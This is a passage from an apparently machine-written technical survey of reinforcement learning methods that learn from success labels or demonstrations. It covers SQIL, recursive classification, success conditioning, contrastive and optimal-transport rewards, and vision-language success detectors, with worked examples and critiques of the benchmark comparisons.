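These tiny percentages still amount to thousands of labels, which is a lot for one person; the bookshelf robot's user answered only 75 questions. The simulator also supplied the exact reward each time, whereas people make mistakes and a success mark is cruder than a numerical reward. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, propose a related method for data with few reward labels. They apply pessimism only to the reward, by using a lower bound on it, rather than to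 the critic or a model of how the world responds. They prove that large amounts of unlabelled data improve the result under weaker conditions than earlier methods needed.

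## Can a policy be learned from the labels without a separate reward?

ORIL and similar methods first learn a reward model from the labels and then use it to train a policy, so any mistake in the reward model carries over into the policy. Several methods skip the reward model. Some use constant rewards, some learn the value of each action directly from the labels, and others copy what the agent did in its successful attempts.

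### Constant rewards

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) does imitation learning without a reward model. The agent's replay buffer starts with expert demonstrations, and every step in them earns a reward of 1. Every step the agent then takes in practice earns 0, whatever the outcome. Each training batch is half demonstration steps and half practice steps.

These rewards seem too crude to teach the agent anything about places the expert never went. The critic fills the gap. It moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

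r + γ log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the actions available in the next state. A step with zero reward therefore still has a high value if it leads back to states where the demonstrated actions earn 1. Behaviour cloning has nothing like this, so an agent that drifts away from the demonstrations doesn't know how to return.

Although the rewards are constants, the average reward for a step varies with how often the expert and the agent take it. If a step makes up a share p_E of the demonstrations and p_A of the agent's own experience, its average reward in a batch drawn half from each is p_E/(p_E + p_A). A classifier perfectly trained to tell expert steps from agent steps would give it the same score, but here no classifier is trained. Once the agent matches the expert, the average is one half for every step.

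Without the fixed proportions, the reward would fade. Four demonstrations and 96 perfect imitations of them would give an average reward of 0.04. Reddy and colleagues state that, under their default settings, the fixed proportions keep the reward for expert behaviour at one half or more, but this holds only while the agent doesn't repeat a step more often than the expert did. If the goal makes up a quarter of the demonstrated steps and 85 per cent of the agent's, its average reward is 0.23. In practice, the fading did no harm as long as Reddy and colleagues stopped training once the critic's error had settled at its minimum.

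They also show that SQIL is closely related to behaviour cloning with an added penalty. Any critic implies a reward,

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)]

and plain cloning leaves that implied reward arbitrary away from the demonstrations. The penalty pushes it towards zero. On seven games and simulated control tasks, SQIL did better than cloning and about as well as a standard adversarial method.

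### Learning the chance of future success

SQIL needs demonstrations that include actions, but *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) introduces a method that needs only pictures of the finished task. The method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier to predict whether the agent will eventually succeed, and the policy picks the actions that the classifier scores highest.

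Let p(s) be the probability that state s is itself a success, and let q(s, a) be the probability of success at a randomly chosen later moment. That moment is the present with probability 1 − γ, the next step with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. Either it is the present or it lies further on, so

q(s, a) = (1 − γ)p(s) + γE[q(s′, a′)]

This is the usual backup equation for a critic, with (1 − γ)p(s) as the reward. The difficulty is that nobody knows p(s).

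RCE gets round this with a classifier C(s, a) that separates steps leading to success from steps in general. If the positive examples carry a total weight equal to the overall chance of future success, the calculation used for goal classifiers gives C/(1 − C) = q(s, a), so the classifier's odds are the probability that the agent wants to maximise. The loss is

−E_log[q log C + log(1 − C)]

where E_log averages over the logged steps. It still contains the unknown q, which the backup equation splits into two parts. For the later part, RCE uses the classifier's own odds at the next step, averaged over the policy's next actions: w = E[C′/(1 − C′)]. For the immediate part, Bayes' rule gives

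p(s) = constant × (share of s among the success examples) / (share of s in the log)

The denominator cancels when we average over the log, which leaves an average over the success examples. Dropping the constant, the loss becomes

−(1 − γ)E_examples[log C] − E_log[γw log C + log(1 − C)]

The first term pushes the success examples towards 1 and the last pushes all logged steps towards 0. The middle term passes credit backwards from one step to the one before. If we set the derivative to zero, the best classifier satisfies

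C/(1 − C) = (1 − γ) × (share among examples / share in log) + γw

so a ratio of two data sets stands where the reward used to be. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when every state and action has its own entry in a table.

In the building with five places, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. With the constant restored, the goal has odds of 1. Stepping from the doorway to the goal has odds of 0.9, turning from the hall towards the doorway has 0.81, and turning towards the ledge has 0. The agent learns to turn towards the doorway although nobody labelled the hall or the doorway.

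Bayes' rule works here only if the person who supplied the examples visits each state about as often as the robot does. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including VICE, make this assumption without stating it. In their example, someone tidies things onto shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly handles the shelf near the floor. If each shelf appears in half the examples but the low one is four times as common in the robot's log, the high shelf gets four times the score. Yet the person would accept either shelf, and the robot can barely reach the high one.

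A cautious version of RCE assumes the worst about the person's habits, so its best policy tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest. Ordinary RCE moves toward this behaviour when it keeps collecting data, because a success that the agent visits often becomes common in the log and its score falls. This is a milder form of the fading that affects VICE. In a simple navigation test with two groups of successes, an agent trained on evenly spread data went straight to the nearer group, while one trained on its own data visited both.

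RCE outperformed several methods with learned rewards on simulated robot-arm tasks. But its classifier was poorly calibrated, so odds of 0.81 from a trained network don't mean an 81 per cent chance of success. RCE also failed when the researchers gave it whole demonstrations instead of final states, presumably because this labels the starting position as a success too.

### Treating a missed goal as another goal's success

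An agent that rarely succeeds has few positive examples. *Hindsight relabelling* produces more by changing the goal after the attempt. If the robot aims for the left slot and the book ends up in the right one, the attempt becomes an example of reaching the right slot. The policy takes the goal as an extra input, π(a|s, g), so it can learn from examples with different goals. In the ten logged attempts, the six failures become demonstrations of how to reach the ledge.

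Hindsight experience replay recalculates the reward for the new goal and then runs ordinary off-policy learning. Goal-conditioned supervised learning uses no reward and imitates the relabelled attempts. Neither method needs human labels, but both need the goal to be a state or something that can be compared with one. This makes a goal such as "any empty slot" harder to specify than it would be with a set of success pictures.

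Relabelling also counts every attempt as a success at something, which can reinforce the agent's bad habits. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) briefly trained a navigation policy to prefer moving right before its real training began. The agent drifted right, relabelling turned these attempts into successes at reaching places on the right, and imitation strengthened the habit. Goal-conditioned supervised learning, a weighted version of it and one form of hindsight experience replay never recovered from this start.

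Zhang and colleagues therefore use each attempt twice. The policy imitates it for the goals it did reach, and also learns how suitable its actions were for the goal it was meant to reach. For an attempt that ends in state s_T with original goal g, every action (s, a) along the way adds the loss

γ^(T−t) × H(p_θ(success at g | s, a), p_φ(s_T, g))

where H is the cross-entropy and p_φ is a second network's estimate of how close s_T is to g. If the book lands far from the left slot, the target is near zero and the policy becomes less likely to repeat those actions when asked for the left slot. The discount puts most of the blame on the last steps, much as the time weights in TW-CRL do.

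The second network learns from the agent's attempts how close two states are. Two states within a few steps of each other in one attempt form a positive pair, and states far apart or from different attempts form a negative pair. In a building with walls, the learned closeness reflects how far the agent has to walk rather than the straight-line distance.

With both signals, the agent overcame the rightward bias. It matched or beat the other methods on five navigation and pushing tasks, and was the only one to learn pushing reliably when actions were discrete. In a navigation task with an obstacle, an agent trained on positive feedback alone got stuck, and one trained on negative feedback alone learned slowly. The drawback is that the method relies on a learned network to judge success. Zhang and colleagues note that this closeness network overgeneralises between unrelated places that produce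 similar sensor readings, so an agent that stops in the wrong corridor could receive credit for reaching the right one.

### A contrast that doesn't involve failure

Contrastive reinforcement learning and contrastive rewards compare different things, despite their similar names. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a critic f(s, a, g) on pairs that match a state s and action a with a goal state g. In a positive pair, g is a state the agent reached later in the same attempt, while in a negative pair it comes from a random point in the data, so no one has to label attempts as successes or failures.

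The best critic is again the logarithm of a density ratio:

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g comes later | s, a) / p(g) ]

The numerator is the discounted chance of being at g in the future, which is the value of action a for an agent whose task is to reach g. The denominator is the same for every action, so the policy can choose the action with the highest f.

In the logged attempts, a turn from the hall to the doorway is always followed by the doorway and then the goal. If both later steps are equally likely to be sampled, the goal makes up half the positives for that turn and none of the positives for the turn towards the ledge. The critic therefore scores the turn to the doorway higher for an agent sent to the goal. An attempt that ended on the ledge supplies equally valid positive pairs for an agent sent to the ledge, whereas GCR, TW-CRL and visitation matching would all count that attempt as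 evidence against its steps. Contrastive reinforcement learning uses the idea of success only in the choice of g.

Picking later states as positives is a form of hindsight relabelling, and Eysenbach and colleagues interpret their result as showing that relabelling can work as a learning algorithm in its own right. One limitation is that the critic estimates values for the mixture of policies that collected the data, not for the policy for reaching g. Another is that the random negatives differ mainly in position, so the critic can separate the pairs without using speed. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to stop at a target, the car reached the position but tended to miss the required speed.

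### Imitating what worked

Success conditioning is simpler than any of these. The designer collects attempts with the current policy π, keeps the successful ones and trains a new policy to imitate their actions. Language model developers routinely do this, under names such as rejection sampling.

Let Q(s, a) be the probability that π succeeds after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the probability that it succeeds from s. By Bayes' rule, the share of successful visits to s in which the agent took action a is

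π₊(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

In the hall, the logged policy turns towards the doorway with probability 0.4 and always succeeds when it does. It turns towards the ledge with probability 0.6 and always fails, so V is 0.4. After one round of imitation, the probability of turning towards the doorway is 0.4 × 1/0.4 = 1 and the probability of turning towards the ledge is 0.6 × 0/0.4 = 0, which solves the task.

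Most tasks are less clear-cut. If the doorway leads to success 90 per cent of the time and the ledge 30 per cent, V is 0.54, and the new policy chooses the doorway with probability 0.4 × 0.9/0.54 = 0.67. Its success rate is 70 per cent. A second round raises the success rate to 81 per cent and a third to 87 per cent.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that this simple recipe solves a precise optimisation problem. Of all the policies within a certain distance of the old one, π₊ has the greatest first-order improvement, meaning the gain from better actions in the states that the old policy already visits. This is a *trust-region* problem, in which an algorithm improves the policy but limits how far it can move. The distance here is the χ² divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over the states in successful attempts, and the data set the limit automatically.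 At each state three quantities are exactly equal:

- the relative gain from switching to π₊ for one action
- the χ² divergence between π₊ and π
- the variance of Q over the old policy's actions, divided by V²

All three are 0.30 in the second version of the hall, where switching raises the chance of success from 0.54 to 0.70.

Exact success conditioning therefore can't lower the success rate from any state. When it fails, it leaves the policy and its success rate almost unchanged. With the two nearly equal options from earlier, which succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, one round raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. A designer can predict this without running the new policy by comparing it with the old one on the successful attempts already collected.

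In practice, training only approximates π₊. If each action always has the same result, a trained policy whose imitation loss exceeds the minimum by Δ per attempt has a success rate within √(Δ/2) of that of π₊. An excess of 0.02 therefore allows a difference of up to ten percentage points. The bound is looser when actions have random results, because the successful attempts include lucky events that the trained policy can't reproduce.

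The method is also closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. One small training step towards π₊ points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The two methods differ when the designer takes many steps on the same batch of attempts.

In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) resolved an open question by proving that, over many rounds, the success rate converges to the best one achievable with actions the initial policy sometimes takes. If the initial policy never tries the window, later policies won't either. For single decisions, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate grows only with log(1/ε), but the multiplier is large when the options have similar success rates. For the pair at 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, their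 formula guarantees a rate within 0.1 percentage points of the best after 346 rounds, while direct calculation shows that 110 are enough. The guarantee is weaker for long tasks with discounting, where the bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε that depends on the task.

### Choosing what counts as success

Success conditioning needs a yes-or-no outcome, so designers who have numerical returns often count an attempt as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. This is risky because the threshold can favour an action with a lower average return. In Wang and colleagues' example, one lever returns 1 or 0 with equal probability and the other always returns 0.9. With a threshold of 0.95, only the first lever can succeed, although its average return is 0.5.

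| What counts as success | New policy pulls the first lever | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| (Stored policy) | 67% | 0.63 |
| A random draw, with probability equal to the reward | 53% | 0.69 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 100% | 0.50 |

The random draw is the faithful translation, because its success rate equals the average reward, and all the guarantees apply to it. A threshold of 0.8 does slightly better because it separates the levers more sharply. With a threshold of 0.95, only lucky pulls of the worse lever count as successes, and the policy ends up worse than it started. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* finds the same pattern with 100 options and gives a general formula for the gain from conditioning on a substitute measure of success. Relative to the gain from the faithful measure, it equals the correlation between the two measures' action values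 times a factor for how sharply the substitute separates the actions. When the correlation is negative, imitation makes the policy worse.

### When failures are worth adding

Success conditioning throws the failed attempts away. Sarangi and Sinha analyse a loss that puts them back:

E[max(0, δ + log π̂(a₋|s) − log π̂(a₊|s))] + λE[−log π̂(a₊|s)]

Here a₊ is an action from a successful attempt and a₋ an action from a failed attempt in the same state. The first term trains the new policy π̂ to give a₊ a higher log-probability than a₋, by a margin δ. The second term is ordinary imitation of successes, with weight λ. A reweighted variant replaces each log π̂ in the first term with log(π̂/π), so the margin applies to the change from the old policy π. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models, uses the same ratio.

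For single decisions, they prove that both variants do at least as well as success conditioning when δ and λ are large enough. The variants do strictly better only if some of the actions that can succeed are more reliable than others. In the original hall, where one turn always succeeds and the other never does, imitating the successes already gives a perfect policy, so the failures add nothing. The same is true of a mathematics problem with an automatic checker, at least in theory, with exact training.

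Setting the margin δ too small hurts performance. If the old policy already picks the better of two actions 80 per cent of the time, the unweighted contrast on its own with δ = 1 lowers that to 73 per cent. Sometimes the worse action succeeds and the better one fails by chance. Those pairs keep lowering the probability of the better action, while the pairs that favour it stop raising that probability once the margin is met. The reweighted variant can't do worse than the old policy, even in long tasks, but it does worse than success conditioning whenever δ is less than log(Q₁/Q₂), the log ratio of the two success rates. In the hall with rates of 90 and 30 per cent, that threshold is 1.10.

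For single decisions, reweighting works better than the unweighted variant when the old policy already favours the better actions, because it builds on that policy's ranking of actions. If the old policy ranks them in the wrong order, the unweighted variant works better because it doesn't use that ranking.

These guarantees don't carry over to longer tasks. Sarangi and Sinha construct one in which both variants do worse than success conditioning for every margin and every finite λ. The problem is that Q measures how good an action is if the old policy makes all the later decisions. In an invented example, the old policy picks each of two doors half the time. The left door gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The right door leads to a room where one action always succeeds, but the old policy chooses it only 40 per cent of the time.

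Training corrects the policy's behaviour in the second room, so the right door then always leads to success. But the data still favour the left door, 50 to 40. Success conditioning shifts only slightly, choosing the left door 56 per cent of the time and succeeding in 72 per cent of attempts. The reweighted contrast with δ = 2 and a small λ chooses the left door 88 per cent of the time and succeeds in only 56 per cent of attempts. In this example, the strong margin that helps with single decisions causes the lower success rate.

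Sarangi and Sinha also tested the losses on a model that finds passages for search queries, with rewards from a frozen ranking model. Their best-trained checkpoint started with an average reward of 0.631. Further training raised this to 0.695 by imitating successes, 0.720 with the unweighted contrast and 0.723 with the reweighted contrast. Those are the best results from many settings of δ and λ. The same ranking model was used for training and evaluation, so on their own the results don't show that the passages were more useful.

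### What is left to exploit

None of these methods trains a reward model and then freezes it, so the policy cannot exploit a frozen model's errors. But SQIL, RCE and contrastive reinforcement learning still train a critic, and the policy can still exploit the critic's overestimates. If a lamp appears in every success picture, for example, RCE's classifier can learn to give high scores to states that show the lamp. Collecting new experience partly corrects this, because the agent adds each state it visits to the log as an ordinary step, which lowers that state's score, much as VICE lowers the score of a false positive. This correction is not available when training from a fixed log.

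Success conditioning has no critic and copies actions from labelled attempts, so it doesn't rely on scores for states outside the data. False labels still limit how well the policy can do. In the earlier example with 10,000 outcomes, exact success conditioning spreads the policy evenly over the 105 that the classifier accepts, and more rounds don't change its success rate of 4.8 per cent. The policy doesn't settle on a single false positive, as an ordinary trained policy might, but with a limited number of attempts it could still drift towards a few of them.

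Repeated rounds are more dangerous when a trick earns the success label more reliably than a genuine attempt does. Suppose a robot makes a genuine attempt to shelve a book 19 times in 20 and succeeds in 70 per cent of those attempts. In the remaining attempt it lays the book flat on top of the shelf, which a frozen classifier accepts 95 per cent of the time. One round of success conditioning barely lowers the true success rate, from 66.5 to 65.3 per cent. After ten rounds the rate is 33 per cent, and after 20 it is 3 per cent, while the labelled success rate rises throughout. Brun and Sun's theorem still holds, but it guarantees convergence to the policy with the most *labelled* successes. Because the same classifier marks every round, the robot is again optimising a frozen scorer, only slowly. A person who marks each round's attempts could stop this by rejecting the flat books, unless the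 camera angle makes them look shelved.

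## Which approach works better under which conditions?

The table below lists the rewards from the earlier sections for the ten logged attempts. In the last three rows, two of the successes serve as demonstrations and the other eight attempts are unlabelled. Flat rewards label each visit 1 or 0, so their row shows the average label for each place.

| Scheme | Start | Hall | Doorway | Ledge | Goal |
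|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state classifier (assumed scores) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Balanced classifier of all steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TW-CRL | −0.006 | −0.045 | 0.73 | −0.87 | 1 |
| Visitation matching (bonus only) | 0 | 0 | +β | −β | +β |
| Flat rewards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ORIL, plain contrast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| ORIL, corrected | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

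The doorway scores higher than the ledge in every row, so every scheme would teach the agent to turn the correct way in the hall. For the final-state classifier, this is true only because we assumed its network happens to score the doorway 0.6. The schemes differ in what the agent does next.

The balanced classifier, flat rewards and both versions of ORIL give the doorway the same score as the goal, because every logged attempt that reached the doorway went on to the goal. An agent that practises with one of these rewards gains nothing from the last step and may stop at the doorway. Retraining on new attempts would soon correct this. For example, adding one failed attempt that spends its last two steps at the doorway lowers the balanced classifier's score there from 1 to 0.78 and leaves the goal at 1. An offline agent can't make new attempts, but the equal scores don't harm it if it copies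 logged actions, because the only logged action at the doorway is the step to the goal.

TW-CRL gives the goal a higher reward because it weights later steps more heavily, and visitation matching does so because it adds the outcome reward of 1. Neither rewards the agent for waiting in the hall. With the balanced classifier, if reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent gets a total reward of 10 for spending 20 steps in the hall but only 3 for walking straight to the goal. TW-CRL does reward hovering at the doorway, at 0.73 per step, until the resulting failures enter the training data. A frozen final-state classifier continues to reward it.

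### What each scheme needs

| Scheme | Failure labels | Outcome check for every new attempt | Practice | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen success classifier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| VICE | No | No | Yes | No |
| Recursive classification (RCE) | No | No | Usually | No |
| TW-CRL and visitation matching | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success conditioning | Only to discard failures | Yes | Between rounds | No |
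| ORIL, corrected | No | No new attempts | No | Yes, or a guess |

Checking every attempt gives the best protection against exploitation of the learned reward, but it requires a person or a reliable sensor each time. VICE and RCE don't need these checks, but they lower the scores of real successes along with those of attempts that exploit the reward. ORIL collects no new attempts that could be checked, so it relies on the policy staying close to the logged data.

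The schemes also differ in how they give credit to early steps. With a frozen classifier, this credit comes from the agent's value estimates, while RCE learns the chance of later success directly. TW-CRL and visitation matching reward steps typical of successes, and ORIL rewards steps typical of the demonstrations.

### With only pictures of success

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with five other methods when a person supplies only examples of the finished task. The other methods were VICE, SQIL, ORIL's reward learning, Xu and Denil's positive-unlabelled method (PURL) and the adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues (DAC). In five of the seven simulated tasks, a robot arm opened a drawer, pushed an object, lifted an object, closed a box or moved an object between bins. In the other two, a robot hand opened a door or hammered a nail. Each method received 200 success states per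 task and was trained five times.

RCE did best on all seven tasks. No other method made progress on the bin or hammer tasks, and SQIL, the next-best method, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of RCE's lead is hard to estimate.

Some of that lead may come from how the team set up the methods. The team computed RCE's training targets by looking ten steps ahead, which substantially improved its results on pushing and on the drawer, but did not do this in its version of SQIL. For the bin task only, the team also changed how RCE combined its two classifiers, because its predictions were too low, and this helped a great deal. ORIL was designed to learn from a fixed log, but here it had to learn from finished states while the agent practised. For both positive-unlabelled methods, the team assumed throughout that half of the agent's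 data was successful, which is far too high for an agent that has not yet succeeded.

However, all the competing methods could solve a simple reaching task, so the team's implementations of them worked. SQIL also did worse with states from whole demonstrations than with final states, which suggests that the lack of full demonstrations did not cause its poor results.

RCE often did about as well with far fewer examples as with 200, needing only 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for the drawer. Adding known failures as negatives made little difference to hammering and made door opening worse, but the failures were all starting states, which probably gave the classifier little information.

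These results are less informative about robots that learn from cameras. With images, the other methods also learned two reaching tasks, though more slowly than RCE, and only RCE made progress at clearing an object off a table. Every method failed on image versions of the original seven tasks. The comparison also left out VICE-RAQ, which learned from camera images on a real robot arm with some help from a person.

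### When someone can check every attempt

Tsao and colleagues compared visitation matching with other ways of adding a learned bonus to the outcome reward. SORS learns a reward that ranks past attempts in the right order. SASR estimates how likely each state is to appear in a successful attempt. A third method uses an adversarial classifier whose success examples stay fixed after the first 20 attempts, and RND rewards novelty. They tuned the size of the bonus for each method and trained each three times.

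On the 16 kitchen tasks, visitation matching learned faster or reached a higher success rate than the other methods. The gap was larger on three tasks in another simulator, where the robot had to move an object from a counter to a cabinet. There, visitation matching reached about 90 per cent success, while the other methods did not improve the robot's initial policy.

The adversarial method differs from visitation matching only in the examples it uses, so comparing the two shows the value of adding new successes during training. The adversarial method also started poorly on four of the 16 kitchen tasks, where the initial policy succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time and its first 20 attempts were more likely than not to all fail.

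Visitation matching lost its advantage when the agent started with many successful examples. On two tasks with 200 demonstrations each, it did no better than GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation method that does not use the outcome reward. Tsao and colleagues suggest that both methods' classifiers had similar training data, because the agent's own success rate started at zero, and that the tasks were simple enough to learn from demonstrations alone. Checking every attempt for success therefore seems most useful when the agent succeeds occasionally but has few good examples.

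They also tested whether the agent needs a contrastive reward to make use of its successes. On seven kitchen tasks, they added an imitation term that made the policy more likely to repeat actions from successful attempts. This did much worse than the contrastive reward at all eight strengths they tried. Choosing the action with the highest classifier score, without learning its long-term value, also did worse. The imitation term resembles success conditioning, but the agent was still learning from the outcome reward at the same time, so the test doesn't show how success conditioning and the contrastive reward compare when each is used alone.

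Tsao and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the success classifiers in VICE and MURAL, but they didn't test either of those methods, or RCE, GCR or TW-CRL. A designer therefore can't tell from their results whether outcome checks are worth the effort compared with a good method that learns from success pictures alone.

### Labelling a fixed log by similarity

For a fixed log, several newer methods skip ORIL's classifier and reward each step for resembling a demonstration. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, a different group from the one behind SERL, match the states of each stored attempt with the states of a demonstration at the lowest total cost. If the attempt has T states and the demonstration has T′, each state carries a weight of 1/T or 1/T′. The method finds the weights μ(t, t′) to move between them that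 minimise

Σ c(sₜ, eₜ′) × μ(t, t′)

where c measures how different a logged state s is from a demonstrated state e. The reward for step t is minus its share of this cost. The method then applies an exponential function, which makes the rewards positive.

Suppose the demonstration is *start, hall, doorway, goal*, and the cost of matching two places is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. A successful attempt matches perfectly, so its total cost is 0. In a failed attempt, the two visits to the ledge have to be matched with the doorway and the goal, so each receives a reward of −0.25 before the exponential is applied. An attempt that stays at the doorway for its last two steps loses 0.25 in total, because only one of those visits can be matched with the demonstrated doorway. This avoids the tie between the doorway and the goal. But the matching ignores order, so walking the route backwards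 would also have a total cost of 0.

Luo and colleagues tested these rewards, called OTR, on nine logs from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline learning. The logs cover three simulated robots (a runner, a hopper and a walker), each at three levels of data quality. For each labelling method, they trained the same offline learner, implicit Q-learning, ten times per log. The table gives total scores over the nine logs; a score of 100 on one log roughly matches an expert.

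| Reward labels | One demonstration | Ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| OTR | 685.5 | 694.3 |
| ORIL | 588.5 | 618.3 |
| Lowest reward for all unlabelled steps | 494.9 | 575.8 |
| True reward | 692.4 | 692.4 |

The weak results in the third row agree with what Żołna and colleagues found for flat rewards. Although OTR had a higher total than ORIL, ORIL scored higher on four of the nine logs, and about two thirds of the gap came from a single hopper log, where ORIL scored 29.7 and OTR 93.2.

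Optimal matching doesn't explain most of the gap either. When Luo and colleagues skipped the matching and compared each step equally with the whole demonstration, the scores still added up to 661. Much of the benefit seems to come from rewarding similarity to the demonstration directly, without training a classifier.

### ReLOAD

Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, measure similarity in a simpler way. Their method, ReLOAD, uses a network f with fixed random weights and trains a second network g to predict its output on the demonstrated moves from one state to the next. The reward for a move from s to s′ is

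r = −‖f(s, s′) − g(s, s′)‖²

The prediction error should be small for familiar moves and large for unfamiliar ones. In the building, the step from the hall to the doorway would get a reward near zero, and the step to the ledge would get a clearly negative one. Staying at the doorway would also be unfamiliar, but so would staying at the goal, unless the demonstration shows it.

The ReLOAD paper includes a theorem that the average error is higher on a broad log than on expert data. The theorem assumes only that *some* of the unfamiliar moves have a higher error than the expert's, which isn't enough to prove this. If half of them had 1.5 times the expert's error and the other half had none, their average would be only 0.75 times the expert's. The evidence for ReLOAD therefore comes from its experiments.

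With one demonstration, ReLOAD scored 733.2 on the same nine logs. AILOT, a more complex transport method, scored 732.8, the true reward 692.4, OTR 685.6, ORIL 433.6 and SQIL 366.9. ReLOAD's 0.4-point lead over AILOT is negligible, since its scores on a single hopper log had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. SQIL's low score isn't surprising, because it was designed for agents that practise.

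ReLOAD's lead over the true reward is harder to interpret. The figures for OTR and the true reward match those of Luo and colleagues, who set the temperature, which controls how strongly the learner favours high-value actions, to 3. Chaudhary and Behera set it to 6 for ReLOAD, so the lead may come partly from this setting rather than from the reward. Both papers also used the true returns to pick the best attempt as the demonstration. Without those returns, a person would have to pick it.

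D4RL's maze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, are closer to learning from success labels than running tasks are, because running has no clear moment of success. Over six maze logs, AILOT scored 427.9, ReLOAD 424.7 and OTR 396.2, while training on the true reward scored 391.3. Neither paper tested ORIL on the mazes.

### Rankings instead of success labels

TROFI, the method of Sestini and colleagues, learns from rankings of attempts. Over 12 robot logs and one video game, it scored 1,051.9, compared with 836.8 for ORIL and 1,026.4 for the true reward. The rankings came from the true returns, not from human judgments. ORIL received episodes from a separate expert dataset, which TROFI did not use.

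About four fifths of TROFI's lead over ORIL came from three logs that contain only expert behaviour. ORIL's classifier can learn little from these logs because it has to distinguish expert demonstrations from other expert attempts, whereas TROFI only has to rank the attempts. On the nine logs that the other papers also used, the total scores were much closer, at 699.7 for TROFI and 661.3 for ORIL.

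TROFI's lead over the true reward depends on choosing the best setting for each log. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 5, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the attempts, and their main results use whichever percentage worked best on each log. They say they made a similar choice for the baselines. If they had used any one percentage throughout, TROFI's total on the 12 robot logs would have been between 960 and 987, slightly below the 992 for the true reward.

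Rescaling the true reward could also improve the learned policy on one of the runner logs, apparently because the learner could then estimate values more accurately. A learned reward can therefore outperform the true one because of its scale, without describing the task any better.

### How far the scores can be trusted

In each of these five comparisons, the researchers who ran the experiments had also developed the winning method. ORIL's scores in the three sets of offline experiments, given in the table, show how much this can affect results.

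| Log | OTR experiments | ReLOAD experiments | TROFI experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 47.0 | 96.3 | 74.4 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 29.7 | 25.1 | 81.8 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 110.6 | 11.6 | 88.1 |
| All nine logs | 588.5 | 433.6 | 661.3 |

The first two columns both use one demonstration, yet the walker scores differ by 99 points. ORIL's total varies by 228 points across the three papers, more than twice the amount by which it trails OTR in Luo and colleagues' own test. ORIL scores slightly higher than OTR in the TROFI experiments, 661.3 to 656.3, but Sestini and colleagues copied the OTR figures from an appendix that used a different offline learner and ten demonstrations.

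The learner can also do well when the reward carries no information. On the expert hopping log, Sestini and colleagues gave every step the same reward, and the policy still scored 95.1 because their learner partly imitates the stored actions. With ORIL's learned reward, it scored 31.7. Designers should therefore test a constant reward on the same log before concluding that a learned reward helps.

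## Do large pretrained models give judgements of success that withstand optimisation?

Most of the methods so far need new labels or demonstrations for each task. A model pretrained on large amounts of text and images can judge many tasks from a written description, and robots have learned useful skills from such judgements. But policies have learned to exploit some of these models, and a model's error rate before policy training is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it.

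### Asking a model whether a robot succeeded

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. The simplest way to get a reward from one is to show it a video of an attempt and ask whether the robot completed the task. TOPReward, a baseline in *Robometer*, asks a pretrained model this question and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. This is the familiar log p reward, computed with a general-purpose model instead of a classifier trained for the task.

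Early vision-language models couldn't give such judgements without further training. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, started with the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo model, whose answers about a simulated household were close to random. They fine-tuned it on recorded attempts in which people had marked the moment of success. They cut each recording into eight-frame clips and paired each clip with a question about whether the agent had completed the task. The correct answer was "yes" if the clip ended in success and "no" otherwise.

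They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On new attempts at familiar household tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 83 per cent and a detector designed for that simulation scored 81 per cent. On unfamiliar tasks, the fine-tuned model scored 59 per cent and the detector scored 50 per cent. Human raters disagreed often enough to limit a person's score to about 88 per cent.

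Pretraining helped more when the scene changed than when the task changed. On a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, separate classifiers for each task were more accurate than Flamingo under the training conditions. Switching to a different camera lowered the accuracy of the classifier for inserting the medium gear from 98 to 53 per cent, while Flamingo's fell from 94 to 90.

Du and colleagues also trained policies for the gear tasks by imitating the human demonstrations that Flamingo judged successful, which is a form of success conditioning. The policies succeeded in 55 to 75 per cent of trials. This experiment doesn't test exploitation, because the policies never searched for behaviour that Flamingo would score highly.

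### Training one reward model for many robots

Reward models need examples of failure, but most large robot data sets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) make failures out of successes. They keep the video and change the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, which leaves the task partly done. Their training set has about 45,000 videos, each scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion).

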